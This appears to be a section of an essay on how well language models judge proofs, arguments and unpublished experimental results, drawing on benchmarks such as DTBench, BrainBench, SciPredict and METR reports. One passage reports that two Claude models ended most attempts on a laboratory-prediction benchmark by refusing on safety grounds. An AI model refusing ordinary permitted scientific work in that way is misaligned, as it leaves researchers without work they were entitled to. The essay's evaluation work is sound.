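Models are often worse at judging their own work. Three of the four models that Dekoninck and colleagues compared judged their own proofs less accurately than the others'. For example, o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs and at least 84.8% of each other model's. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found a similar difference for o3 but none for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One plausible explanation is that the same mathematical weakness that led a model to write a false step can make it miss the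 error when it marks the proof.

Models catch some of their own mistakes. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write solutions and then mark each step of their own work. A model that marked every step correct would be right only about the steps it had got right. The models consistently did better than that.

Similarly, being able to perform a vault didn't make the gymnastics judges better at rating it. Collins and Evans's distinction between doing a field's work and assessing it therefore seems to apply to models too, even in mathematics, so we can't infer how well a model judges from the theorems it has proved.

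### Decision theory questions with answers

Some philosophical questions have definite answers. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box, or take it together with a second box that contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind. Philosophers disagree about what you should do, but they can agree about what each decision theory recommends.

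Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Under evidential decision theory, your choice is evidence about what is in the closed box. If you take only that box, you can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you take both, you can expect $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. The theory therefore recommends taking one box. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of your choice matter. The closed box's contents are already fixed, and taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more either way, so this theory recommends taking both.

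DTBench, one of the three tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, has 407 multiple-choice questions about situations of this kind. Oesterheld wrote most of them and Cooper checked every answer. Epoch AI gives the score for random guessing as 40%. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes a question of this general type, which asks whether Alice should wear a sleep mask when she enters the room in a version of the problem with transparent boxes. To answer, you have to work out how seeing the money would affect her choice, and how the prediction of that choice would affect the money. Another 130 questions in DTBench ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box, and don't count towards the score.

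Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 questions correctly. Most of the questions were original, so it probably didn't get this score by repeating published verdicts.

Models have therefore nearly solved DTBench but remain well short of the ceiling on LMCA. This is probably because DTBench specifies the situation and lists the possible answers, while a judge on LMCA has to interpret a text, decide how much of the position an objection threatens, and weigh considerations that no theory ranks. The raters' taste may also contribute to the difference. Unfamiliarity with the subject is unlikely to explain it, because LMCA also includes arguments about decision theory.

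### Predicting results before they are known

Experiments are another way to check models' judgements. If a model predicts an unpublished result, it can't be repeating what people have said about that result.

Luo and colleagues introduced an early test, BrainBench, in 2024. *Predictive Credit* (2026) describes it as a test of predicting neuroscience findings from descriptions of studies. Each item contained a real paper's abstract and a copy with altered results, and the task was to pick the real one. The models were right about 81% of the time on average, and neuroscientists about 63%. The researchers counted whichever version a model assigned the higher probability as the model's answer, so the models' judgements came directly from text prediction.

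This result is some evidence against premise 2, because learning to predict text gave the models some ability to predict findings. A sceptic could reply that altering an abstract may leave traces in the wording, or that many findings in neuroscience resemble earlier ones. Traces in the wording would make the result uninteresting, but resemblance to earlier findings would not, since human experts also use earlier findings to judge what is likely.

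Training on outcomes can improve such predictions considerably. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a small model predicted which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. Training on the outcomes of other pairs raised its accuracy from 20.13% to 77.1%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the untrained model may often have failed to give a usable answer. This makes 50% a fairer baseline than 20.13%.

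Good judges also need to know when they can't tell. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models and experts to predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The experts were right about 80% of the time on questions they considered predictable from established principles, and about 5% of the time on those they thought only an experiment could settle. The models could not tell which of their own predictions to trust. *SciPredict* treats this as a bigger problem than their accuracy, since a scientist could use a judge that was often wrong if it could tell which questions needed an experiment.

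Even where models' judgements can be checked, the results used to check them can be noisy. *TasteVal* (2026) asks models to predict the scores of machine-learning experiments. When the researchers ran 24 of the experiments nine times each, the scores varied enough that even a perfect judge would make some errors.

*Science Prediction Universe* (2026) has the best protection against memorised answers. It covers laboratory experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, and keeps each outcome hidden until the model has committed to a prediction. But Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 ended most of their attempts by refusing on safety grounds. All 11 other model configurations have scores on 94 tasks, but all 13 have scores on only 28, so the overall ranking partly compares models on different tasks.

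### Does success carry over to questions without answers?

Some evidence suggests that skill at tasks with easily checked results carries over poorly to judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It found that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts". Yet according to METR's *June 2026 progress report*, the agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify.

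One reason may be that a test that is easy to run can replace judgement. Suppose an agent's attempts succeed 10% of the time and it can test 20 independent ones. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the agent can't test them and has to choose one at random, its chance of success is 10%. So a finished program may show only that the agent could tell when a test had passed.

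METR's finding is mainly about strategic judgement, such as planning and anticipating an opponent, so it doesn't directly show how well agents assess arguments. Developers have also released stronger models since March. But the finding is still a good reason not to treat impressive software as evidence of sound judgement elsewhere.

Proof marking is more relevant, because the model has to reach a verdict by reading an argument, without a program to check its answer. But training that improves a model's marking in one area of mathematics may help little in others. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a small model on 1,733 marked proofs, nearly all from school-level competitions. Its accuracy on new proofs of that kind rose from 70.7% to 83.8%. On undergraduate problems it rose from 72.1% to 75.0%, which is within the margin of error.

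Skill at checking proofs probably carries over to some philosophical arguments but not others. Noticing that premise 1 about Aunt Dahlia only reports a belief is much like finding a false step in a proof. But a model could mark every proof correctly and still be bad at judging how far an analogy about someone born without legs undermines a theory of freedom, which is a different kind of task.

We could test the first kind of judgement directly by writing critiques in LMCA's style about questions from DTBench. One critique might argue, fluently and at length, that evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes when the predictor is 99% reliable, while another might make the correct point clumsily. If we mixed these with critiques on disputed questions, we could see whether a model that answers the multiple-choice questions almost perfectly also recognises the same mistakes inside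 an argument.
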